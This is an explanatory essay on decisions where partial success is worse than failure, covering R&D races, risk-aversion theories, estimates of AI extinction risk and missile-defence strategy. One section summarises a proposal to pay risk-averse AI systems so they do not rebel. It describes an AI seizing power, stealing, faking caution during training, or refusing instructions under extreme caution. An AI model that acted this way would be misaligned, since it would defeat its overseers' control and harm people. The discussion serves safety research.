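- Klette and de Meza (1986), in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, found that when invention times are distributed symmetrically around their average, a winner-takes-all patent race cannot be safer than is best for society and may be riskier.
- Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that the gap between the private and social optimum depends on how lopsided the distribution of discovery dates is, and on how much people dislike risk.
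- Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, reached the opposite conclusion, that competition produces too little risk. His explanation turns on the gap between what research is worth to a firm and what it is worth to society.

These results rest on different assumptions, so none of them establishes what real firms do. They also compare risk-taking with what is best for society, which is a separate question from whether a firm gains by choosing more spread.

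Counting only the best result is harder to justify when partial success does harm. If a useless second invention can simply be ignored, two attempts are better than one, apart from the cost. But two independent attempts at the running bet have a 51% chance of at least one full success and a 64% chance of at least one partial success. Unless someone can discard the partial success, it may still do harm even if the other attempt fully succeeds.

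How much risk a contestant chooses also depends on its position in the race. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one, and relates this to the idea in sport that the side that is behind has nothing to lose. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson) finds a similar pattern when players can change the spread of results but not the average. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

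Some experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' unsafe choices followed the state of the competition more than the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. The unsafe option also sped up progress, so participants who chose it were not choosing only more spread.

A laggard does have something to lose if partial success is worse than failure. A developer at *m* = −3 will almost certainly fail. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 increases the chance of full success to 0.6%, but also increases the chance of partial success from 0.1% to 6.1%. With the running payoffs and no separate prize for winning, the project's value falls from −10.1 to −12.3. A large enough prize could reverse that, but the calculation would still need to include the harm.

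Competition can increase risk-taking even among contestants who start out equal. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) models scientists who compete for a limited number of equal prizes, such as faculty jobs. Each scientist chooses a project, and projects that are less likely to succeed are worth more if they do. The prizes go to the most valuable successes. If everyone chose projects with the same probability of success, any one of them could do better by choosing a slightly riskier project, because its success would beat all the others and it would be only slightly more likely to fail.

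In a small group, this leads to a mixture of choices, with some scientists hoping that enough of the others will fail. In a very large group, everyone chooses a project whose probability of success equals the number of prizes divided by the number of scientists. With 25 prizes for every 100 scientists, that probability is 25%. If scientists can be rewarded for safe work instead, some stay out of the contest unless the prize is large enough to draw everyone in.

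Gross and Bergstrom also consider two scientists of unequal skill and find that the more skilled one tends to choose the riskier project. This need not contradict Cabral, in whose model the leader has a head start to protect. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the more skilled scientist has a better chance of succeeding at any difficult project, and so gives up less safety by attempting one.

This result depends on the model having only two outcomes, with failed projects worth zero and doing no harm. Suppose a scientist also lost a fraction *L* of a prize for every miss. With 25 prizes per 100 scientists, following the crowd would be worth 0.25 − 0.75*L*. A scientist who chose a project certain to succeed would win no prize but lose nothing. If *L* were greater than one third, the safe project would be better and scientists would leave the crowd. A moderate penalty for misses can therefore limit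 how much risk the contest produces, if the scientists bear the penalty themselves.

The organiser of a contest can also influence how much risk contestants take by changing the prizes. In Suzuki's model, two people try to solve the same problem, and each chooses between a safe method that takes a known time and a risky one that might be much quicker or much slower. When only the first to finish wins, the slowest contestants never choose the safe method, even if it would be better for them when working alone. For difficult problems, this can delay the solution. Suzuki shows that a second prize, or a prize that sometimes depends on absolute performance, can restore the best level of risk-taking. His second prize rewards a solution that arrives later but still works. Where partial success is the worst outcome, a second prize for a product that almost works would be a mistake, because it would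 reward developers for producing that outcome.

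## How attitudes to risk change the answer

So far the developer has cared only about the average result. The bet in the running example averages +3, so it is just worth taking. Many people would turn it down because it has a 40% chance of losing 60. Decision theorists describe such caution in several ways, and the three below each reverse the decision when applied to the same payoffs and probabilities.

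### Three kinds of caution

Economists usually represent caution by a utility curve that flattens as payoffs rise. A simple example is *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA, where the utility of a payoff *w* is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

The coefficient *α* measures how strongly the person dislikes risk. With *α* = 0.01, someone offered an even chance of 100 points or nothing would settle for a sure 38. The word "constant" means that this answer doesn't change as the person gets richer. The running bet then has this expected utility:

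| Outcome | Payoff | Utility | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | +100 | 0.632 | 0.3 | +0.190 |
| Failure | −10 | −0.105 | 0.3 | −0.032 |
| Partial success | −60 | −0.822 | 0.4 | −0.329 |
| Expected utility | | | | −0.171 |

A sure payoff of −100 × ln(1.171), or about −15.8, has a utility of −0.171. This developer therefore considers the bet as bad as a certain loss of about 15.8 points, even though the bet gains 3 points on average.

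Someone far less cautious than this would still reject the bet, because its margin of 3 points is tiny compared with the distance between the outcomes. A coefficient of 0.0014 is enough, and a person with that coefficient would value the even chance of 100 at about 48.3, barely less than its average of 50.

CARA utility also has an upper limit of 1 but no lower limit. Even if full success were worth infinitely many points, it would contribute 0.3 to the expected utility instead of 0.19, and the total would still be −0.06. At *α* = 0.01, no payoff from full success is large enough to make a 30% chance of it worth these losses.

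The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a different rule in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), called *risk-weighted expected utility*. The calculation starts from the worst payoff, which the developer is sure to get at least. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might instead use *r*(*p*) = *p*², which treats a 60% chance as though it were 36%. If each point of payoff counts equally, the running bet is then worth

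−60 + 0.6² × 50 + 0.3² × 110 = −60 + 18 + 9.9 = −32.1

The 50 is the improvement from partial success to failure, and the 110 is the further improvement from failure to full success. The developer has a 60% chance of an outcome at least as good as failure. Squaring the probabilities gives the average payoff a developer would get by running the bet twice, independently, and keeping the worse result.

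Under *maximin*, the most cautious of the three rules, the developer chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The worst outcome of attempting is −60 and the status quo is 0, so the developer declines. Probabilities don't matter, so the answer would be the same if partial success had a one-in-a-million chance. A maximin developer would turn down even a project that could only succeed or fail, because failure, at −10, is worse than the status quo.

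Caution also makes it more important to know what shape the payoff has. This table repeats the earlier comparison of three shapes, with the same probabilities, for each kind of decision-maker:

| Shape of payoff | Expected value | CARA, *α* = 0.01 | Risk-weighted, *p*² | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with every improvement | +39 | +30.3 | +15.9 | −10 |
| All-or-nothing | +23 | +12.3 | −0.1 | −10 |
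| Non-monotone | +3 | −15.8 | −32.1 | −60 |

Mistaking the non-monotone project for an ordinary one led the risk-neutral developer to overrate it by 36 points. The same mistake leads the CARA developer to overrate it by 46 points and the risk-weighting developer by 48.

The break-even probability rises too. If four in seven attempts that fall short of full success are partial successes, the chance of full success has to exceed 27.8% for the risk-neutral developer, 44.9% for the CARA developer and 54.5% for the risk-weighting developer. The maximin developer has to be certain of full success.

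### Is the extra weighting rational?

Expected-utility theorists accept that caution can be rational, since a CARA developer maximises expected utility. They disagree with Buchak about a developer whose payoffs are already utilities, which by the usual definition include the person's dislike of risk. If +100, −10 and −60 are utilities in that sense, applying the CARA curve to them counts that dislike twice. An expected-utility theorist then has to say that the developer should take the bet, while Buchak would allow the developer to refuse.

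In expected utility theory, people can be cautious only if each additional good thing matters less to them than the last. But someone might value the hundredth point exactly as much as the first and still refuse the running bet, because they will live with one of its outcomes rather than the average. Buchak argues that such a person must also decide how far a chance of doing well makes up for a poor guaranteed minimum. Their beliefs and desires don't settle this, and in her view reason permits more than one answer.

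The main reply appeals to *independence*, one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility. It requires that a result two gambles share with the same probability should not affect which gamble a person prefers. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, notes that CARA satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and that rank-dependent theories such as Buchak's do not. People who break the axioms can be led into *money pumps*, sequences of trades that each look attractive but together leave them worse off.

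In one example, the developer who squares probabilities owns a project that will pay 100 if a coin lands heads and 60 if it lands tails. A dealer offers to replace the 60 with a 75% chance of 100 and a 25% chance of nothing.

Before the toss, the original project is worth 60 + 0.5² × 40 = 70. With the replacement, the chance of getting 100 is 87.5%, and the project is worth 0.875² × 100 = 76.6, so the developer pays the dealer 2 points to make the swap. If the coin lands tails, the gamble is worth only 0.75² × 100 = 56.3, and the developer pays 2 more to get the 60 back. The developer ends with 98 after heads or 56 after tails, but would have had 100 or 60 by refusing both trades. Heads gives 100 with or without the swap, yet the developer preferred the gamble to the 60 only while heads was still possible.

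A developer who foresees this can avoid it by refusing the first trade, which saves the fees but gives up the plan the developer preferred before the toss. Alternatively, the developer can make the first trade and then keep the gamble, which means acting against a later preference. Both options have drawbacks that an expected-utility maximiser never faces. These drawbacks matter a good deal to a laboratory that makes hundreds of related decisions, and less to someone facing a single bet with no one offering trades. The argument shows that risk-weighting can be awkward to live by, but not that it is irrational to refuse the running bet.

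### Repeating a bet and surviving it

People often argue against caution by pointing to the long run. Someone who takes the running bet 100 times gains 300 on average but has about a 33% chance of ending behind. After 10,000 bets, the chance of being behind is negligible.

This argument persuades the developer who squares probabilities. That developer rejects a single running bet but would accept a package of about 160 or more, because the package's average gain grows faster than its spread as bets are added. The argument doesn't persuade a CARA developer because, as *Risk-Averse AIs* explains, a CARA agent who dislikes each of several independent bets also dislikes the whole set. For the developer with *α* = 0.01, taking a hundred running bets is as bad as losing about 1,580 for certain.

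The long-run argument also assumes that the developer can keep betting after a loss. If a partial success bankrupts the developer or gets the whole line of research banned, the chance of getting through ten bets is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. However many bets the developer plans, it will make at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 on average, so the plan is worth at most 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 points, compared with 300 for a hundred bets that the developer could survive losing.

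The danger of ruin also changes the value of a single bet. If the developer's later opportunities are worth *V* and a partial success would end them, the attempt is worth 3 − 0.4*V*, so it is a bad bet whenever *V* is above 7.5. This is true even if the developer is not averse to risk.

Small risks of ruin add up in the same way. A 1% chance of ruin per attempt leaves a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts. A developer who judges each attempt separately may accept the 1% risk every time without noticing that the total risk of ruin is 63%.

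### Growth, longer lives and the risk of extinction

Society's choice over dangerous AI combines a curved utility function with a loss that ends all later choices. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting. Besides the model described earlier, in which society decides how long to run the AI, his 2023 working paper has one with a single, immediate risk. If society adopts the AI, everyone dies with probability *δ*. Otherwise consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Death has a utility of zero, so adoption is worthwhile when

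(1 − *δ*) × (value of the future with AI) > (value of the future without it)

The highest acceptable *δ* depends mostly on a number *γ*, which measures how fast marginal utility falls. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if *γ* is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. Jones gives these cutoffs, where "halved mortality" means that AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% and so doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years:

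| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, halved mortality | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The figure in the middle row is only 7.1% because utility has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth adds little. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, roughly six times consumption per person. If today's consumption counts as 1 and *γ* is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, so a year of life is worth 6 now and can never be worth more than 7. Jumping from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk if people would otherwise stay at 6 for ever. But ordinary growth at 2% would deliver half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the justifiable risk falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

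Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Extra years and extinction risk are "in the same units", as Jones puts it, because both change life expectancy. The cutoffs in the last two rows therefore rise to between a quarter and a third when AI also halves mortality.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on what AI offers. With infinite consumption and *γ* = 2, giving future years more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, since there is more to lose. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%. Part of this increase comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones gives another example without this faster growth, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan.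 A utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

These figures depend on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each individual faces the same danger in both cases, but Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the cutoffs. He also leaves out spending on safety. A follow-up paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), calculates that, given the value US policymakers put on a life, they should be willing to pay $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. If safety spending can reduce the danger at that price or less, society has a better option than accepting the risk or giving up the technology.

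Jones's model is a bet with two outcomes. To add a third, worse outcome, suppose some catastrophes leave people alive in a state as much worse than death as life without AI is better than it. If *k* is the share of catastrophes that do this and *R* is the value of the future with successful AI divided by its value without AI, the cutoff becomes (*R* − 1)/(*R* + *k*). For *γ* = 2, *R* is 1.051 if AI only speeds up growth and 1.409 if it also halves mortality.

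| Catastrophes that are worse than extinction | 10% growth | 10% growth, halved mortality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Half | 3.3% | 21.4% |
| All | 2.5% | 17.0% |

The cutoffs fall by less than one might expect, because people in this model already lose a great deal by dying. If the bad state were ten times as bad and every catastrophe led to it, the cutoffs would fall to about 0.5% and 3.6%.

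If half of all attempts left the world unchanged, the acceptable chance of extinction with faster growth alone would fall from 4.9% to 2.4%. The chance of success would be halved, and it would still have to exceed the chance of extinction by the same ratio.

A developer can't use the utility formula to decide whether surviving a partial success would be better than dying, because the formula was built to value gains from a comfortable starting point. When *γ* is 2, it gives a negative value to life on less than one seventh of present US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less and want to go on living.

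### Bostrom's calculation and its critics

Bostrom measures success mainly in years of life, the benefit that raised the acceptable risk most in Jones's model. His 97% ceiling on the risk comes from comparing 1,400 expected years with 40, which suits someone who cares only about the average number of years. Suppose a more cautious person values a lifespan by its square root, so that the first 40 years count for more than any later 40. If we treat both figures as certain lifespans, a risk *x* is acceptable when (1 − *x*) × √1,400 > √40, so the ceiling falls to 83%. Buchak's rule with squared probabilities gives the same ceiling, since (1 − *x*)² × 1,400 > 40 is equivalent. Maximin can't rank the options because both have the same worst outcome, since anyone might die tomorrow even without superintelligence.

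Caution alone therefore doesn't reverse the result. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion using models in which each additional year of good life is worth less than the one before, and says that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He also considers people who value benefits less the later they come. If life after AI is no better than life now, this impatience always favours a later launch, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life, which are far in the future. If life after AI would be much better, impatience can favour an earlier launch.

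A third outcome matters more here than in Jones's model. The table adds a cautious decision-maker to the earlier example, in which some unsuccessful launches leave survivors in a state worse than death. It shows the highest acceptable chance of an unsuccessful launch when the alternative is never to launch.

| Unsuccessful launches that are worse than death | Expected years | Squared probabilities |
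|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 83% |
| One in ten | 88% | 62% |
| Half | 65% | 39% |

The ceiling on acceptable risk stays at 65% or higher throughout the first column and the top row. It falls to 39% when half of unsuccessful launches are worse than death and the decision-maker is also cautious. So a person who finds a very high risk acceptable needs to be confident both that failure means a quick death and that only the average outcome matters.

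Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* raises objections to Bostrom's analysis that changing the numbers would not answer. The analysis counts only people now alive, and it counts their well-being rather than what they want. Many of them care about future generations, as Häggström does. He expects that the average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would think the question mad rather than answer 95%, or even 1%, though he offers no survey to support this. He also thinks anyone planning to launch superintelligence should first have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

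Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and defends the calculation only as one component of a more complex view. That answers the objection that it ignores future generations, at least if someone supplies the other components, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent. Whoever launches the system applies one attitude to risk to everybody, and if reasonable people differ in how much risk they will bear, no single ceiling on risk is right for all of them. Jones's model has the same implication, since poorer people in it would accept more risk than richer ones in exchange for growth.

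### Making AI systems risk-averse

Developers might also choose an AI system's own attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training systems to treat money, computing power and other resources as CARA agents would, and then paying them for their work. This is meant to protect people from a system that turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend. Such a system might gain by seizing power, and it has little to lose by trying if it gets nothing for cooperating.

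In the main example, the AI has *α* = 0.01 per dollar and a 50% chance of taking over the universe. A failed attempt leaves it with nothing. If it cooperates, it believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay the promised amount *x*. Because utility can't exceed 1, the attempt is worth at most 0.5 however much the universe contains. The AI cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

which requires about $394. Spread over time, at a discount rate of 10% a year, that comes to roughly 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe.

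The coefficient doesn't have to be exact. At one ten-thousandth of that risk aversion, the required payment is about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which a very capable system could easily earn. But too much risk aversion can lead an AI to steal. In an example from *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates if *α* = 0.01 but steals if *α* is above about 0.07.

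The example is again a bet with two outcomes, but here a worse outcome would favour people. Even an unpaid AI would not rebel if a failed attempt left it more than about $69 worse off than cooperating. The proposal doesn't rely on this, because an AI facing shutdown or modification may have nothing left to lose.

*Risk-Averse AIs* sets out the proposal's limits. Payment works only if the AI thinks people are more likely to pay than a rebellion is to succeed. An extremely powerful system might be almost certain it would succeed, so the proposal mainly concerns earlier and weaker systems, which could be paid to reveal bad goals or to help make their successors safe. The AI also has to believe the offer, which can be hard because developers control most of what it sees and may have made false offers before.

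Caution is also hard to train, because developers can teach a system to be cautious with small sums but can't safely let it practise on a real chance to take over the world. They could train it on prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes up to $100,000, but those stakes are still far below those of a takeover. In early experiments with language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes. A system that already had ambitious goals might also fake caution during training.

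Because CARA utility has no lower bound, a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare would give enormous weight to futures worse than extinction, even very unlikely ones. *Risk-Averse AIs* warns that such an AI might refuse instructions that slightly raised the chance of such a future, or try to drive humanity extinct to rule it out. The paper therefore advises developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare, unless rules, laws and human instructions constrain what the system may do.

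## Partial success that provokes an opponent: missile shields and nuclear programmes

The running example assumes that partial success causes a loss of 60. Such a loss can arise when a half-built capability alarms an opponent before it can protect its owner. The opponent then attacks or arms itself, and the developer ends up worse off than if the project had failed completely. People have made this argument most often about shields against nuclear missiles and programmes to build nuclear weapons.

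### Why an imperfect shield can invite an attack

Suppose a country builds a shield that can stop 100 warheads, and its opponent has 1,000.

| | Warheads launched | Get through without a shield | Get through the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent strikes first | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Opponent retaliates after the owner has struck first | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A missile shield that can stop 100 warheads is almost useless against a surprise attack with 1,000, because the remaining 900 would destroy the owner about as thoroughly. The shield becomes valuable if the owner strikes first and destroys all but 50 of the opponent's warheads, because it can then stop every warhead fired in retaliation.

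The opponent can make the same calculation. It deters attack by being able to retaliate, and the shield takes that ability away. In a crisis, the opponent therefore has a reason to fire early, while 900 warheads would still get through. Fear that the owner might strike first is enough, even if the opponent doesn't think the owner wants a war. The owner knows this, and so has more reason to strike first. A shield that everyone knows is useless doesn't create this pressure, and a perfect shield protects its owner no matter who fires first.

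Fetter (1994), in *Strategic Defenses*, made the same calculation with real forces. After the Cold War, the United States considered a system of about 1,000 interceptors in orbit and several hundred on the ground. It was meant to stop small attacks of up to about 100 warheads, the full load of one Russian submarine. Fetter assumed that each of the two layers would destroy 90% of the warheads it engaged, so only one in a hundred would get through both.

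An American first strike on Russian forces at their peacetime level of readiness would leave Russia able to retaliate with about 830 warheads, of which fewer than 30 would get past the shield. But if Russia fired 500 missiles at American missile silos, the orbiting layer would destroy only about 50 of them, and other warheads arriving earlier could use up the ground-based interceptors.

A shield designed for 100 warheads could stop about 800, partly because retaliation would come from many places and probably not all at once, so more of the orbiting interceptors would pass within range. The defender could also spread its shots more thinly. If each interceptor has a 54% chance of a hit, a layer might fire three at each of 100 warheads to destroy 90% of them. Against 300 warheads, it could fire one at each and destroy about 160. Two such layers could destroy about 320 of 600 warheads, compared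 with 99 of 100 in the attack they were designed for.

Even in this case, the warheads that got through could kill 5 to 10 million Americans, so a first strike would not be safe for the United States. If Russia had already put its forces on alert, its retaliation could still kill 50 to 100 million, with bombers delivering more than half of the explosive power. Fetter worried that military planners tend to assume the worst about their own weapons and the best about the other side's. He also thought the problem would grow as arsenals shrank. With only 500 warheads on each side, the shield might stop the retaliation completely.

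### What "partly effective" means

Fetter's 90% per layer was an assumption. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, shows what such a figure depends on. Let *T* be the chance that the defence detects a warhead, recognises it and tracks it well enough to fire. Let *k* be the chance that one interceptor destroys it, and *n* the number of interceptors fired at it. If the shots are independent, the chance of destroying the warhead is

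*K* = *T* × (1 − (1 − *k*)^*n*)

If a defence stops each warhead with probability *K*, its chance of stopping all *W* warheads is *K*^*W*. *K* is the probability that the defence tracks a warhead and recognises it as real, multiplied by the probability that at least one interceptor then destroys it. More interceptors raise only the second probability, so they don't help if the radar loses a warhead or the defence mistakes it for a decoy. To have an 80% chance of stopping all ten warheads in an attack, the defence must track and recognise each one with a probability of at least 97.8%, however many interceptors it has.

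Wilkening calculates that a shield with 100 interceptors at one site could roughly meet that standard if *T* were 98.5% and *k* were 70%, firing no more than four interceptors at each warhead. Applying the same figures to attacks of different sizes gives these results:

| Warheads in the attack | Shots at each | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 79% |
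| 25 | 4 | 0.6 | 56% |
| 50 | 2 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1 | 31 | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 1 at every tenth warhead | 931 | Practically zero |

The same shield is close to full success against ten warheads and close to failure against a thousand. It would be a partial success against the 50 warheads in the first example, letting about five through instead of none, so an owner who struck first would probably still lose several cities.

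Decoys weaken the defence, because two convincing decoys for each of the ten warheads would give the interceptors thirty targets to cover. Interceptors can also perform worse than expected. Wilkening reports that designers expected a *k* of 80 to 85% from the new interceptors of the time, whereas the Patriot missiles used in the 1991 Gulf War apparently achieved between 9% and 25%, and possibly less. At 25%, about three of the ten warheads would get through even with four shots at each.

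An opponent can't measure *k* from outside, and a cautious one will assume it is high. So a shield can provoke an opponent even if it gives its owner little protection. This complicates the distinction between failure and partial success, because a shield that doesn't work is a harmless failure only if the opponent knows it doesn't work.

### Whether the owner ends up worse off

A small nuclear state has too few missiles to destroy the United States, but it can threaten a city or two. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) examines how a missile shield would affect a confrontation with such a state. Neither government would deliberately start a nuclear war, but both can engage in *brinkmanship*, in which each stays in a crisis while the risk of losing control of events rises, and the one willing to run more risk prevails.

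Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would accept in order to prevail. If prevailing is worth *w*, backing down costs *s* and a nuclear strike costs *d*, the resolve is (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*). A shield that removes a fraction *e* of the damage raises it to

(*w* + *s*) / (*w* + (1 − *e*)*d*)

Suppose the prize is worth 10, a strike means a loss of 90, and backing down loses nothing. Suppose also that the opponent's resolve is thought to be around 40%, because the opponent has more at stake.

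| Effectiveness of the shield | Owner's resolve | Likely course of the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | The owner stays out |
| 50% | 18% | The owner probably stays out |
| 90% | 53% | Either side may think it can outlast the other |
| 99% | 92% | The opponent backs down |

The danger is greatest in the third row. Both governments may press on when they don't know which of them is more determined. If they knew, the less determined one would give way before any risk built up. In Powell's model, the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States rises as the shield improves, and falls below its original level only once the shield is virtually flawless. The chance that a weapon hits the United States follows a similar curve, although a better shield stops more of the missiles fired. Powell cites an estimate by William Perry, a former US defence secretary, that the planned system might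 be 80 to 90% effective on the test range and much less effective in operation.

Powell finds that a missile shield increases the expected payoff to the United States on balance, even though the risk of a nuclear strike first rises and then falls as the shield improves. The risk rises at first because the country chooses to press harder for things it wants, and it gets them more often. A government that cared only about keeping nuclear weapons off its cities would instead rank partial success last. Powell calls his numerical results suggestive, and they leave out what the shield costs and any new missiles the opponent builds in response.

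In *Defensive Weapons and Star Wars*, Giacomello and Lambertini (2016) study two nuclear powers that face each other over many periods. In each period, either country gains by attacking, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. Each refrains because an attack would bring punishment in the next period, so peace lasts only if both care enough about the future. The *discount factor* measures how much a country cares, from 0 if it cares only about the present to 1 if it gives the next period equal weight.

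If an attack gains its author as much as it costs the victim, the lowest discount factor that keeps a country peaceful is

¼ × ((1 − rival's shield) / (1 − own shield))²

Without shields the threshold is 0.25 for both countries, and it stays at 0.25 if both have equally good shields, because each would suffer less from punishment but also gain less from attacking. If only one country has a shield that blocks 20% of an attack, its threshold rises to 0.39 and its rival's falls to 0.16. If the shield blocks half, the owner's threshold reaches 1, and with a better shield no amount of patience keeps the owner peaceful.

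In this model, the danger keeps growing as a one-sided shield improves. This supports the claim that unequal shields are dangerous, but not the claim that mediocre shields are worse than excellent ones. Only the shield's owner is tempted to attack, whereas in the first example the opponent also has reason to fire early.

Glaser (1984), in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad*, doubts that the superpowers would be safe even if both had excellent shields. If each were nearly invulnerable, a modest improvement in one side's ability to penetrate the other's shield could give it a great advantage, so both would have strong reasons to keep arming. On this argument, a country that achieved full success might not keep it for long.

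Other analysts thought the dangerous middle stage could be avoided. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, concluded that the superpowers could move to strong defences without a period in which either had a great incentive to strike first. They thought such a transition less likely if the defences were open to attack, or if both sides kept adding weapons that could destroy protected targets but did no more to protect their own forces. According to *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990), a small enough shield could stop accidental launches and attacks by minor powers without upsetting the balance, though the first phase of the planned American system seemed too large. Fetter's figures are less reassuring, even for limited defences, partly because he was looking ahead to much smaller arsenals.

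### The case for wider defences

The United States has a limited shield, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, designed for attacks on the scale that North Korea might launch. In 2025 President Trump announced a much more ambitious system, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space. In May of that year his administration said it would cost $175 billion and take about three years to build. Outside analysts have doubted both figures.

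Ellis (2025), in *Re-examining National Missile Defense Strategy*, argues that the United States should defend itself against China and Russia too. She accepts that complete protection is unrealistic, but thinks a partial shield could still serve its purpose. If China threatened to fire a few missiles to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, even moderate defences would leave Chinese leaders less sure that the threat would work. Ellis adds that decades of American restraint did not stop China from rapidly expanding its arsenal.

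Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, expects a missile shield to deter small attacks. Without a shield, an enemy could hit a handful of American targets with a few missiles, and Washington might respond in kind or negotiate. A shield would force the enemy to launch dozens or hundreds to be sure of the same damage, at the risk of an overwhelming response. Peters thinks this deterrence matters more as China joins Russia as a nuclear equal of the United States, since the two together might achieve a successful first strike that neither could manage alone.

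On this view, every improvement raises the payoff, so a half-effective shield is worth having. The disagreement with Fetter is largely about which attack to plan for. A partial shield is most useful against a small coercive strike, and most alarming to an opponent considering how it would retaliate with the forces it had left after a large strike against it. The same shield can be both useful and alarming, in which case whether it is worth having depends on which danger is more likely.

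Peters also argues from history that the United States could have carried out a successful first strike on the Soviet Union during the first 15 years of the Cold War and chose not to. This is fair evidence against the idea that a protected country will attack as soon as it can. It is weaker evidence of how frightened the Soviet Union was, and the first example depends on the opponent's fear. Peters acknowledges that rivals might see a country with both a secure means of retaliation and first-strike superiority as highly threatening.

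Ellis denies that missile defences set off arms races, pointing to the years after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The record is mixed. Fetter reports that China responded to the superpowers' first missile defences in the 1960s with work on a larger missile, multiple warheads and decoys. President Putin described the new Russian nuclear weapons he presented in 2018 as an answer to the American withdrawal. Neither case shows how much the two countries would have built otherwise, and neither does China's recent expansion. Ellis takes that expansion as proof that restraint failed, but it might also be insurance against shields the United States could build later.

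An arms race alone would not make partial success much worse than failure. If the opponent buys enough missiles to cancel the shield, the owner has wasted its money, as it would have with a shield that never worked. The outcome is worse if the opponent also keeps more weapons ready to fire. Fetter warns that putting bombers back on quick alert and sending more submarines to sea would create more opportunities for accidents and misunderstanding. This seems the most plausible way a mediocre shield could harm its owner without anybody choosing war. But nobody has shown that partial success in missile defence is worse than failure. The case still rests on an argument about incentives. No nuclear power has fought another across such a shield, and Powell's model, the only one of these to calculate the owner's expected payoff at each level of effectiveness, shows a gain.

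### Nuclear programmes and the window before the weapon

The argument is simpler for a country trying to build a nuclear weapon. A working arsenal deters attack, and a country with no programme gives its rivals no nuclear reason to attack. A country partway through a programme may have reactors or enrichment plants that its rivals can see and bomb, but no weapon to retaliate with. It can remain in this position for years.

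Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the country acquired a weapon, and 20 by fighting a war to prevent that. If the war would certainly succeed, the rival should attack once it thinks the chance of a weapon is above 20%. Early progress can push the rival's estimate above 20% well before the country has any protection.

A country that expects its weapons programme to provoke an attack should not start one, so it is puzzling that preventive wars happen. Debs and Monteiro (2014) model this problem formally in *Known Unknowns*. If a rival could see every investment in weapons, and the resulting shift in power would hurt the rival more than a war, the threat of war would be enough to prevent the investment. In their model, preventive wars happen because the rival sees only imperfect signs. A country may start a programme hoping to finish it unnoticed, and a rival may act on misleading signs and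 attack a country that has no programme at all. They apply the model to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

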